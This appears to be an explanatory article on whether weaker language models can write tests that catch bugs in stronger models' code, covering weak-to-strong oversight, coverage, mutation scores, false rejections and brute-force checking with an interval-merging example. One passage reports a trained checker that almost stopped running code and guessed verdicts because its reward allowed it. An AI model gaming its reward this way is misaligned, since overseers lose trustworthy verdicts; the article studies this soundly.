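# Can weaker models write tests that catch stronger models' bugs?

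## What does a test need in order to catch a bug?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether the results are right. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write a good deal of code. They can also write tests, so one model can check another's code. This is difficult when a weaker model has to judge a stronger model's solution to a hard problem, because the weaker model could not have written that program itself. It can still write and run tests, but how reliable its verdict is depends on what a test has to contain and what a passed or failed test proves.

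Researchers who study AI oversight care about this case because people may end up in the weaker model's position. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of code too complex for people to check. Nobody could experiment on such a system, so they proposed using a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong model in place of the superhuman system. In their experiments, the strong model trained on the weak model's answers, some of which were wrong. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained this way by a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two. Experiments in which a weaker model tests a stronger model's code use the same setup, with tests in place of answers. They also share a limitation that Burns and colleagues acknowledge,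 that today's weak models may make different kinds of errors from the ones people will make.

Burns and colleagues ranked models by the computing power used in their initial training. For testing, it is better to rank them by success at the task itself, so that a model (or a person) is weaker than another if it solves fewer problems of the same kind from scratch. Model size is a poor substitute for this measure. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to find inputs that break faulty contest programs. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), succeeded for 66% of the programs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, succeeded for 52%.

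### The parts of a test

A program's specification describes what the program should do. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) requires it to be explicit and open to inspection, like a written requirement or the comment at the top of a function. A test is an input together with a way to decide whether the program's output on that input is right. Usually the test writer supplies an expected output, and the program passes if it returns exactly that. Software engineers call the way of deciding the test oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. A test suite is all the tests used together on one problem, and a program must pass every test to pass the suite. A reference solution is a program already known to be correct, so running it yields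 expected outputs. Researchers who grade tests have a reference solution, but the weaker model normally doesn't. If it did, it could submit that solution instead of testing the stronger model's program.

Here is a small case. The specification: given a list of intervals, merge those that overlap, count intervals that share an endpoint as overlapping, and return the result in order. A coder writes this in Python:

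```python
def merge(intervals):
    result = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if result and start <= result[-1][1]:
            result[-1][1] = end
        else:
            result.append([start, end])
    return result
```

The function sorts the intervals by their starting points and goes through them in order. If an interval starts before the previous merged one has ended, the function joins the two, but it wrongly uses the second interval's end instead of the larger of the two ends.

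Given [1,3], [2,6], [8,10], the interval-merging function correctly returns [1,6], [8,10], so the test passes. The test also runs every line of the function, including the faulty one, so the suite's coverage (the share of the program's lines that the tests execute) is already complete. The function wrongly keeps the end of the later interval instead of the larger end, but in this test 6 is both. To expose the bug, a test needs one interval nested inside another. For example, given [1,10], [2,3], the function returns [1,3] instead of [1,10].

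Even an input with nested intervals doesn't always expose the bug. Given [1,10], [2,5], [4,12], the function wrongly shrinks its merged interval to [1,5], but then extends it to [1,12] when it processes [4,12], and returns the correct answer. To expose a bug, an input has to reach the faulty line and make it compute a wrong value, and that value has to make the output wrong.

A test needs both an input that triggers the bug and a correct judgment of the output. Someone who runs the function on [1,10], [2,3] and sees [1,3] can't tell that this is wrong unless they know the answer should be [1,10]. The table shows the results of four tests, some of which have the wrong expected output.

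| Input | Expected output in the test | Faulty function returns | Correct function returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3], [2,6], [8,10] | [1,6], [8,10] | [1,6], [8,10] | [1,6], [8,10] | Both pass, so the test misses the bug |
| [1,10], [2,3] | [1,10] | [1,3] | [1,10] | The test catches the bug |
| [1,4], [4,5] | [1,4], [4,5] | [1,5] | [1,5] | The test rejects both, wrongly |
| [1,10], [2,3] | [1,3] | [1,3] | [1,10] | The faulty function passes and the correct one fails |

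A test can therefore fail by passing a wrong program (a miss) or by failing a correct one (a false rejection). The writer of the [1,4], [4,5] test overlooked the rule about shared endpoints. The test rejects the faulty function, but only by accident, and counting it as a catch would overrate the writer. The last test is the worst, because its writer chose an input that could expose the bug but made the same mistake as the coder and expected the wrong answer. *Accepted but Wrong (2026)*, a study of models repairing code after a software library changes, found that a model that misreads a release note tends to write tests that agree with the misreading.

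A test input can also be invalid. If the specification guarantees that every interval starts before it ends, a failure on [5,2] is not evidence of a bug.

### Which of the two needs is harder to meet

A suite rejects a program as soon as one test fails, so adding tests makes it less likely to miss a bug but more likely to reject correct code, since any test may be wrong. Suppose a test writer draws ten random pairs of intervals. Four random endpoints are equally likely to form a separate, a crossing or a nested pair, so each test has a one in three chance of exposing the bug, and all ten miss it with probability (2/3)^10, which is under 2%. But if each expected output has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a correct function passes all ten tests with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the suite rejects about 40% of correct functions.

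*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how well language models choose test inputs and how well they predict the correct outputs for short Python functions. The models' test suites accepted only 19–42% of correct solutions. The researchers then kept the inputs but replaced each wrong expected output with the one a reference solution returned. The repaired suites still caught 94% of wrong solutions, so the inputs were good and the problem was the expected outputs. Most of the models were open ones with at most 72 billion parameters, writing in a single pass without reasoning first. Reasoning first narrowed the shortfall for an Opus model from Anthropic but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The result may not hold for hard problems, where inputs that expose a bug are themselves difficult to find.

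False rejections do harm because developers learn to ignore a checker that often rejects correct code. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code (2026)* compared tests that a model wrote from the written rules with tests that it wrote without them. The tests written without the rules had wrong expected outputs in 3 of 36 cases and falsely rejected correct code on 33% of their checks, while the tests written from the rules made neither error. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, tuned an automated code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss more bugs. They value a finding by multiplying the damage it would prevent by the chance that it is right, then subtracting both the effort of having a person check it and the harm of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that the finding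 is wrong.

### Running a program and reading it

The weaker model could judge the program by reading it, without running tests. To find the interval bug that way, it has to notice a missing comparison in one line or trace the loop itself. If it runs the function on [1,10], [2,3], the computer executes the loop and the result is exact.

How much this saves depends on how long the program runs. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, gave models the source code and an input, forbade them to execute anything, and asked for the output. They built 400 cases, each with one input that makes the program run briefly and one that makes it run longer. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, was right on 93.0% of the short runs and 77.0% of the long ones. The weaker Qwen3.8-27b fell from 82.0% to 44.2%. So the distance between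 them was 11 points on short runs and about 33 on long ones, and execution removes exactly the part of the work where the weaker model falls furthest behind. (The longer inputs also changed the values and the paths through the code, so length alone may not explain the drop.)

The best models can usually predict what a short function will output without running it. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro predicted more than 99% of outputs correctly, even after they altered the inputs. GPT-5.2 dropped from 99% to 80% under the same change. Models do much worse on real projects. Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, asked five models 480 questions about what happens during execution in 12 Python projects, and the best model answered about 37% correctly.

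Models that judge code by reading it also lean towards rejecting it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers? (2026)*, models that judged short programs against their requirements without running tests often rejected correct code, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. In *Beyond the Verdict*, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and no tools called about 87% of the faulty programs in one collection faulty, but it could produce an input that broke the program for only 17% of the easier ones and 11% of the harder ones. On a second collection, where a third of the programs were correct, its verdicts were right about 65% of the time, compared with 67% for rejecting every program.

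When the same model could run code, the share of wrong programs it broke rose from 16% to 41% across both collections. Those runs also gave it several turns, so running code may not explain the whole increase. Running a program shows the test writer only what the program does, so the test writer still needs another source for what the program should do.

### What a failed test proves and what a passed test doesn't

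A counterexample is a legal input on which the program gives a wrong result, and one is enough to prove that the program has a bug. The input [1,10], [2,3] does this for the interval function, whatever else the function gets right. It makes no difference who found the input, even if a weak model found it by chance after a hundred useless attempts, because anyone can rerun it. This helps weak overseers, since a valid counterexample proves the bug regardless of the stronger coder's reputation.

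Passing tests does not generally prove that a program is free of bugs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception, which is that if there are few enough inputs, one can try them all. For the interval function, there are 169,455 non-empty lists of up to three intervals with whole-number endpoints from 0 to 9. A computer can test them all in seconds, and if every test passed, that would prove the function correct on those lists, but not on longer ones.

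Wrong programs can pass a programming contest's tests. One collection that Deng and colleagues used holds 1,046 submissions that had passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found a counterexample. A single input can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is correct, so they had to reward the two cases differently when they trained their own checker. In a trial run that rewarded only correct verdicts, the model almost stopped running code, because 85% of the training programs were wrong and it could usually be right by guessing. They then gave most of the reward for a wrong program only if the model found an input that broke it. For a correct program, they still had to reward an "accepted" verdict alone.

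How much a pass raises the odds that a program is correct depends on how often the suite misses bugs. If half of all programs are wrong, and a suite catches nine in ten of those and never rejects a correct one, then about 9% of the programs that pass are wrong. If the suite catches none of them, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, the tests written without the rules came close to this second case. When all of them passed, the code was about as likely to be wrong as right. A pass on a stronger model's program can mean that the program is right or that the weaker model's tests left out the input that breaks it, and the pass alone doesn't show which.

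### Three kinds of evidence

Most measurements of the miss rate come from programming contests. The problem statements are precise, the organisers hold hidden tests, and researchers can check by machine whether an input is legal and whether it makes a program fail. The problems are also hard enough that strong models still get some wrong. Deng and colleagues assembled 900 programs written by five models and five human competitors for 39 contest problems.

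Short functions, a few lines long with a sentence or two of specification, are easier to study, and many older results rely on them. But strong models now rarely fail at them, so tests have few bugs to catch. On eight logic tasks, *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* found no natural bugs in 45 valid submissions.

Whole software projects are the most important setting in practice and the hardest to measure. A test there may first have to build objects and imitate outside services, as Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a survey of 178 publications. The specification may be scattered over documentation and old code, or known to someone but never written down. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) counts a failing test as a true positive only if it ought to fail, but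 acknowledges that two engineers may disagree about whether it ought to.

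## How is the quality of a set of tests measured?

The bugs in a new program are unknown, so researchers can't directly count how many a test suite misses. Instead, they can score the suite using only the program, which doesn't require knowing about any bugs, or they can collect programs they know are wrong and count how many the suite rejects. The second method comes closer to what an overseer wants to know, but it requires a reference solution. A weaker model checking a stronger one normally has only the program, so it matters whether scores from the first method predict how many wrong programs a suite would reject.

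### Coverage

Line coverage is also called statement coverage. Branch coverage measures decisions, so an `if` is fully covered only when the tests have made its condition true at least once and false at least once.

The test on [1,3], [2,6], [8,10] runs every line of the interval function and also has 100% branch coverage. When the function reaches [1,3], the result list is empty, so the condition is false and the function appends the interval. [2,6] overlaps [1,3], so the condition is true and the function merges them. [8,10] starts too late to overlap, so the condition is false again. The test misses the bug even though it also satisfies a stricter rule, under which each half of a compound condition must decide the outcome by itself at least once. Standards for safety-critical software such as DO-178B have a similar requirement.

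Coverage records only that a line ran, not which values it computed or whether they matched the expected output. Deleting the expected output from a test with 100% coverage would leave coverage at 100%.

Coverage also doesn't account for code that the coder left out. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should average the whole numbers from n to m, round the result and write it in binary, but return −1 if n is greater than m. The faulty version omits the −1 rule. One ordinary test, such as n = 1 and m = 5, executes every line. The test that exposes the bug, n = 7 and m = 5, executes no new line, so a tester guided by coverage would discard it as redundant. The interval function has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its bug is a missing comparison.

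### Mutation score

A mutation tool makes many copies of a program, puts one small change into each, and runs the test suite on every copy. If some test gives a different result on the changed copy (the mutant) than on the original, the suite has killed that mutant. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants, excluding those that behave exactly like the original on every input, since no test could kill them.

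The correct interval function differs from the faulty one only in the line `result[-1][1] = max(result[-1][1], end)`, which keeps the larger of the two ends. Here are six mutants of the correct function, with the result of running the one-test suite on each.

| Change to the correct function | Output on [1,3], [2,6], [8,10] | Killed? |
|---|---|---|
| `max` becomes `min` | [1,3], [8,10] | Yes |
| `and` becomes `or` | Crashes on the first interval | Yes |
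| The line that appends an interval disappears | Empty list | Yes |
| `<=` becomes `<` | [1,6], [8,10] | No |
| The sorting disappears | [1,6], [8,10] | No |
| The larger end becomes the later end | [1,6], [8,10] | No |

The suite kills three of the six mutants, a score of 50%, although its coverage is 100%. Each surviving mutant points to a missing test: one with intervals that share an endpoint, one with intervals out of order, and one with an interval nested inside another. The last mutant in the table is the coder's actual bug, and adding the test [1,10], [2,3] kills it.

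The mutation score depends on which changes the tool makes. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used the common set of the time, which replaces constants and operators, alters branch conditions and deletes statements. None of these changes turns `max(result[-1][1], end)` into `end`, though the paper proposes a new kind of mutant for similar mistakes, which replaces a call with one of its arguments. If the programmer had instead written the same logic as `if end > result[-1][1]`, followed by the assignment, replacing `>` with `!=` would reproduce the bug exactly. So two programs that behave identically can give the same suite different mutation scores.

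A weaker overseer faces a worse difficulty, because the table starts from the correct function and the overseer has the faulty one. The faulty function contains no `max`, so the mutants that change it can't be made. Suppose a suite has three tests, which are the original one, one on [1,4], [4,5], and one on [8,10], [1,3]. It scores 100% by killing every mutant in the table that can still be made from the faulty function, but the faulty function passes all three tests.

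Catching artificial bugs is useful as a measure only if it goes along with catching real ones. Two assumptions link them, both going back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The first is that programmers write nearly correct code. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues) limits this to competent programmers who understand the task well, and holds that even their wrong programs will be "close" to right ones. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests which catch simple errors will often catch much more complicated ones too.

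Either assumption may fail for a strong coder on a hard problem. Suppose a contest problem requires comparing whole combinations of choices, but the program takes the best-looking choice at each step. No small edit would correct that program, and a test suite that kills every small mutant of a correct program may contain no input on which the step-by-step method gives a wrong answer.

### Do these scores predict which bugs a suite catches?

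Mutants stand in fairly well for bugs that human programmers made. Just and colleagues collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants. For each bug, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes it, which gave 480 pairs of suites. If mutants resemble real bugs, the suite that catches the bug should also kill more mutants. That suite killed more mutants in 75% of the pairs, but covered more statements in only 46%. Of the bugs, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant. For 17%, the researchers could find no kind of mutation that would have produced a coupled mutant.

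A large suite tends to cover more code and catch more bugs simply because it is large, so part of any correlation between the two may be an effect of size. Inozemtseva and Holmes showed in 2014 that most of the correlation between coverage and effectiveness could disappear when the suites compared had the same number of tests, according to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026). *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found only weak correlations for mutation scores too. But it also found that the suites with the top scores caught significantly more real bugs than random suites of the same size, so writing tests to kill surviving mutants is still worthwhile. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) also found benefits in a dataset of almost 15 million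 mutants. Developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests, and past high-priority bugs were coupled with mutants.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the older analyses with tests written by 11 language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models wrote 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a fixed version. A suite caught a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one. When the models wrote tests from the fixed version, models whose suites had higher branch coverage also tended to catch more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across models (1 would be a perfect match, 0 none). The correlation was equally strong for mutation score. Among suites by the same model, though, both correlations were weak. One could use the scores to choose a model to write tests, but not to decide whether to trust a particular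 suite.

When the models wrote tests from the buggy version, coverage no longer predicted test quality, either across models or within one. Mutation score was unavailable because a mutation tool needs a suite that passes on the unmodified program, and that requirement removes the tests that expose the program's bug. A weaker model faces the same situation whenever it tests a stronger model's incorrect program.

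Coverage has also become so easy to achieve that it is a poor measure of test quality. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage was near 100% while mutation scores varied, and the correlation between the two was 0.11. Suites with more test code tended to have lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.39), so length doesn't indicate quality either.

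### Bugs in model-written code

All of the bugs so far came from people, but Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied bugs that language models make. They had five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) write Python functions for four standard collections of tasks, with ten attempts per description. The descriptions included the originals and versions that earlier researchers had deliberately made ambiguous or incomplete. Of the 233,300 resulting programs, 73,785 behaved differently from the reference solution on some test. The researchers discarded 43,272 of these as too easy to catch, then kept the hardest to catch for each task and model. That left 6,066 wrong programs, each caught by fewer than a quarter of the available tests.

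They then had a language model write a pool of tests and built suites by drawing tests from it at random. They kept a test only if it raised the chosen score, and stopped when the suite scored as high as the whole pool. They built 100 suites per program for each of three scores. For each suite, they recorded whether it triggered the bug, meaning that the wrong program's output differed from the reference solution's on some input, and whether it detected the bug, meaning that the test's expected output also differed from the wrong program's output.

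Suites chosen for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the bugs on average, those chosen for branch coverage 38.9% and those chosen for mutation score 32.2%. All three kinds detected only about 1–2%. For around a third of the bugs, the tests made the code produce a wrong output, but those tests nearly always passed because the expected output was wrong too. Hamidi and colleagues then had models rewrite the expected outputs from the task description without seeing the code. For the suites chosen by mutation score, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The largest gain was from 1% to 28.6%, on GPT-5-mini's bugs in one collection.

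Hamidi and colleagues also found that, for a given number of tests, inputs chosen to get a high value of any of the three scores triggered hardly more bugs than inputs chosen at random.

They conclude that models make different mistakes from people, since mutants are coupled to human bugs and apparently not to the models' bugs. That may be right, but they selected bugs that few tests expose, while Just and colleagues took whatever bugs developers had fixed. Some of the wrong programs also result more from a bad task description than from a coding mistake. The low numbers apply to the hard-to-catch bugs in short Python functions, and most of the wrong programs in the original set were easy to catch. The hard-to-catch bugs still matter most to an overseer, because they are the ones that get past the tests.

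Since coverage of the code works badly here, Tambon and colleagues measured coverage of the description instead. They split the description into separate requirements and asked a language model whether a given test follows from them. Then they artificially increased the model's attention to one requirement. If this made the model more confident that the test follows, they counted the requirement as covered. In the averaging example, only the test on 7 to 5 covers the rule about returning −1, so without that test the rule would be uncovered. Tests guided by this score revealed 49% of the bugs in one collection of short functions and 57% in a collection of contest problems, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by code coverage.

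A weaker model could compute this score because doing so requires neither a reference solution nor a program. But the score comes from the model's own reading of the description, so a requirement the model misunderstands could count as covered when it isn't. The tests still missed about half of the bugs.

### Detection rate, verifier accuracy and false rejection

Researchers who do have a reference solution can measure a suite directly. Suppose that for each problem they have collected some programs they know to be wrong and some they know to be correct. Then:

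- Detection rate = wrong programs that the suite rejects ÷ all wrong programs.
- Verifier accuracy = problems on which the suite rejects every wrong program ÷ all problems.
- False rejection rate = correct programs that the suite rejects ÷ all correct programs.

The first two measures come from *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which computes expected outputs with a correct program and so has no false rejections to count. A mutation score is a detection rate for automatically generated wrong programs. The one-test suite catches three of the six mutants in the table, so its detection rate on them is 50%, and the interval problem counts as a failure for verifier accuracy.

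The mistaken test from the previous section, which expects [1,4], [4,5] to come back unmerged, rejects every correct program, so its false rejection rate is 100%. It also rejects five of the six mutants, a detection rate of 83%. It accepts only the mutant with `<` in place of `<=`, which has the same mistake. By detection rate alone, this test looks much better than the sound one. Figures for weaker test writers are therefore hard to interpret if they leave out false rejections.

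The false rejection rate may have no definite value when a task description is ambiguous. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, wrote 20 task descriptions that each leave one rule open, such as whether to merge intervals that only touch. Either reading is correct, so a suite that accepts only one rejects programs that are correct under the other.

False rejections matter more as the coder improves. For example, a suite might catch 90% of wrong programs and reject 5% of correct ones. If 10% of the coder's programs are wrong, then out of 1,000 programs the suite rejects 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones, so a third of its rejections are mistaken. If only 1% are wrong, the same suite rejects 9 of the 10 wrong programs and about 50 of the 990 correct ones, so more than four in five of its rejections are mistaken.

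Verifier accuracy is a much stricter measure than detection rate. If a suite catches each of ten wrong programs with an independent probability of 95%, it catches all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. Ma and colleagues had almost 37 wrong programs per problem on average, and the same suite would catch that many only 15% of the time. So a verifier accuracy means little without the number of wrong programs, and figures from different collections aren't comparable. Real misses tend to cluster on certain problems, which makes the drop somewhat smaller. If suites catch every wrong program on half of the problems and each one with a probability of 90% on the other half, the average detection rate is still 95%, but verifier accuracy with ten wrong programs is 67% instead of 60%.

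All of these measures assume the suite is fixed before it is run on the wrong programs. When the test writer instead sees a specific wrong program before writing a test against it, researchers report hack success, the share of wrong programs for which the writer finds a valid counterexample.

### Why adding tests stops helping

Suppose a single test exposes the bug in a randomly chosen wrong program with probability p. If tests were independent, n of them would catch the bug with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which quickly approaches 100% as n grows. But one writer's tests resemble each other. Someone who has written ten interval tests without thinking of nested intervals will probably leave them out of the eleventh. Let r be the correlation between two tests' success in exposing the bug, so that r is 0 if they succeed independently and 1 if they always succeed or fail together.

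Ma and colleagues work out the effect of this as follows. The number of tests that expose the bug varies more when tests are correlated: its variance is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent tests. Survey statisticians deal with the same problem, for example when they interview several people from one household, by treating n correlated answers as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Putting that number in place of n gives a detection rate of roughly

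1 − (1 − p)^(n / (1 + (n − 1)r)).

As n grows, the exponent approaches 1/r, so detection levels off near 1 − (1 − p)^(1/r). With r = 0.1, no number of tests is worth more than ten independent ones, and with r = 0.25 no more than four. For p = 0.3 the formula gives these detection rates:

| Number of tests | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 72% | 59% |
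| 10 | 97% | 85% | 67% |
| 20 | over 99% | 91% | 71% |
| 100 | over 99% | 96% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 97% | 76% |

The formula replaces the tests' different chances of success with one average, p, and the different correlations between pairs with one average, r, and assumes that neither average changes as the suite grows. It also assumes that correlated tests can be counted as a smaller number of independent ones. This gives the correct variance, but detection depends on the probability that no test exposes the bug, which the variance doesn't determine.

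Two made-up cases show how much this can matter. In the first, half of the bugs are each caught by 50% of tests and the other half by 10%. Then p is 0.3, r is about 0.19, and the formula predicts a ceiling of 85%, yet a hundred tests would catch practically every bug. In the second, half of the bugs are each caught by 60% of tests and the rest by none. Here p is again 0.3 and the formula predicts a ceiling of about 56%, but the true ceiling is 50%. So a real ceiling exists only when there are some bugs the writer would never think to test for. Otherwise, more tests keep catching more bugs, but slowly. In either case, a new kind of input helps more than another test like the earlier ones.

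For easy bugs, a few tests are enough. Liang and colleagues compared suites of three tests each on 180 short Python tasks, using tests whose expected outputs they had checked against a reference solution. They used one collection of wrong programs to pick the suites that caught the most and the fewest, and drew a third suite at random. They then ran all three on a separate collection, made with different kinds of mutation. The high-scoring suites caught 92.3% of these wrong programs, the random ones 91.3% and the low-scoring ones 62.0%. Careful selection avoids bad suites, but its gain of one percentage point over random choice was within the margin of error.

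But those wrong programs were very easy to catch. For three tests to catch 91.3% of them, each test alone must catch more than half, whereas Hamidi and colleagues kept only bugs that fewer than a quarter of tests expose. Of the 1,236 wrong programs in the second collection, 1,232 were mutants of the reference solution, and models wrote the other four. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well random tests would catch a strong coder's subtle mistakes.

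## Can a weaker model know the right answer to its own test?

A test needs an expected output, and working one out takes some of the same knowledge as solving the problem. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HarnessLLM*, call it a paradox that the model writing the tests is often much weaker at the task than the program it tests, since otherwise nobody would need the program. In *Nexus* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote tests for seven collections of programming tasks, and researchers checked the faulty tests by hand. In every collection, about 80% or more of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had a faulty input.

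A model writing a test case needs to know the right output for only one input, while a program has to be right on all of them. Someone who can't write a function to merge overlapping intervals can still see that [1,10] and [2,3] merge into [1,10], though they would need a program to merge a thousand intervals. So a weaker model can often supply the expected output for a small, simple input, but a stronger model's bugs may not show up on such inputs.

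### Inputs that break programs are harder to answer

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on 170 short Python tasks. Each task came with a wrong program, written by a small model, that still passed between 50% and 95% of the official tests. One prompt gave the test-writing model only the task description and asked for any valid test. The other added the wrong program and asked for a test that program would fail.

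| Model | Instruction | Input breaks the program | Expected output is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Any test | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| | Break the program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Any test | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| | Break the program | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | Any test | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
| | Break the program | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |

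When the smaller Qwen model tried to break the program, it found error-revealing inputs more often by 13.5 percentage points, but it got the expected output right less often by 16.5 points. Useful tests, which need both, hardly became more common. Two Llama models with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The larger Qwen model and GPT-4o lost no accuracy, and their share of useful tests roughly doubled or better. So the trade-off seems to affect mainly models that are near the limit of what they can work out. (The instructions also differ in whether the model saw the wrong program, which can itself spoil expected outputs. In an experiment that *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes, fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when models wrote tests from faulty code.)

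These models date from 2024, and later ones do better on the same tasks. Prasad and colleagues had raised the larger Qwen model's share of useful tests to 34.7% by training it specially for this work. Liu and colleagues gave the 170 tasks to Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size that reasons before it answers and had no special training. Its inputs broke the wrong programs about as often as the trained model's did (56.4% against 56.1%), but 49.3% of its tests were useful. The gap between its share of inputs that broke the program and its share of useful tests was larger on contest problems from Codeforces, where a more capable coder wrote the wrong programs. There, 43.2% of its tests had an input that broke the program, but only 31.5% also accepted the correct one.

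Small models that don't reason first still do badly on contest problems. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared models' expected outputs with those of three accepted programs, using only inputs on which the programs agreed. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the programs on 28% of inputs, and a newer 9-billion-parameter one matched them on 50%. Each model could write up to three tests per attempt, and every test was right in only 3% of the smaller model's attempts and 5% of the larger one's. Better reasoning raises the limit on which problems a model can handle, but a weaker model checking a stronger one on hard problems is past its limit more or less by definition, so it needs a way to judge outputs that it couldn't work out unaided.

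### Brute force

A brute-force solution is a slow, simple program that is easy to get right. The weaker model writes it directly from the specification, generates many small inputs, runs both programs on each one, and reports any input on which they differ. For the interval problem, such a program can list every point that the intervals cover and then read off the unbroken stretches:

```python
def merge_slowly(intervals):
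    covered = set()
    for start, end in intervals:
        covered.update(range(2 * start, 2 * end + 1))
    result = []
    for point in sorted(covered):
        if point - 1 not in covered:
            result.append([point // 2])
        if point + 1 not in covered:
            result[-1].append(point // 2)
    return result
```

The program doubles every endpoint so that the gap between 2 and 3 contains a point. Otherwise [1,2] and [3,4] would look joined. It would fail as a submission if endpoints ran to a billion, because it would have to store two billion points, but with endpoints from 1 to 4 it finishes immediately.

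Six intervals have endpoints from 1 to 4, which gives 36 ordered pairs. The faulty function fails on only two of them, [1,4] with [2,3] in either order. Ten random picks from the 36 find the bug with probability 1 − (34/36)^10, or about 44%. Trying all 36 always finds it, even if the weaker model doesn't suspect that nested intervals are the problem. A wider range makes random picks more effective here. With endpoints from 0 to 9, 420 of the 2,025 ordered pairs expose the bug, and ten picks find it about 90% of the time.

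The best evidence for this method comes from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*. They had a language model invent contest problems and write both a fast and a brute-force solution to each. They kept a problem only if the two solutions agreed on every test that the slow one could finish. This comparison raised the share of correct fast solutions from 86% to 94% and threw out 27% of the problems. These figures imply that, of every 100 problems, about 14 began with a wrong fast solution, and the comparison caught roughly ten of those. It also discarded about 17 problems whose fast solution was right, presumably because the slow solution or the tests were wrong. An overseer would have to look into all 27 discarded problems, which is a lot of work to find about ten wrong solutions.

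In the same experiment, about 4% of the invented problems were solvable, but not by the model that invented them. So a model can sometimes state exactly what counts as a right answer to a problem it can't solve. A brute-force solution needs little more than such a statement and a way to run through the possibilities.

The slow program helps only if the weaker model is more likely to get it right than the fast one. *DuET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, on contest-style tasks by running its own full attempt at each problem instead of a slow program. When the model's program was correct, all of its expected outputs were too, but when the program was wrong, only 39.4% of them were correct. Having the model write an outline in plain words and trace it by reasoning gave 53.9% on the tasks where its program was wrong. The tracing became unreliable once a calculation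 ran past about 100 steps.

Running a brute-force solution also doesn't help if the weaker model has misunderstood a rule, because the solution will compute wrong answers and correct programs will seem to have bugs. And models don't always use brute force where they need it most. Liu and colleagues sorted the tests that one of their models wrote by how the tests checked outputs. On easy problems, the model often wrote a second solution to compare with, but on difficult ones it more often typed in expected outputs that it had worked out itself.

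### Properties of a right answer

A test can also check a property that every right answer must have. When merging intervals, the output must cover exactly the same points as the input. Given [1,10], [2,3], the faulty function returns [1,3], so the point 5 is in the input but missing from the output. This reveals the bug even if the test writer doesn't know that the answer is [1,10]. This works on inputs of any size, because a test can pick random points and verify that each is covered by both the input and the output or by neither.

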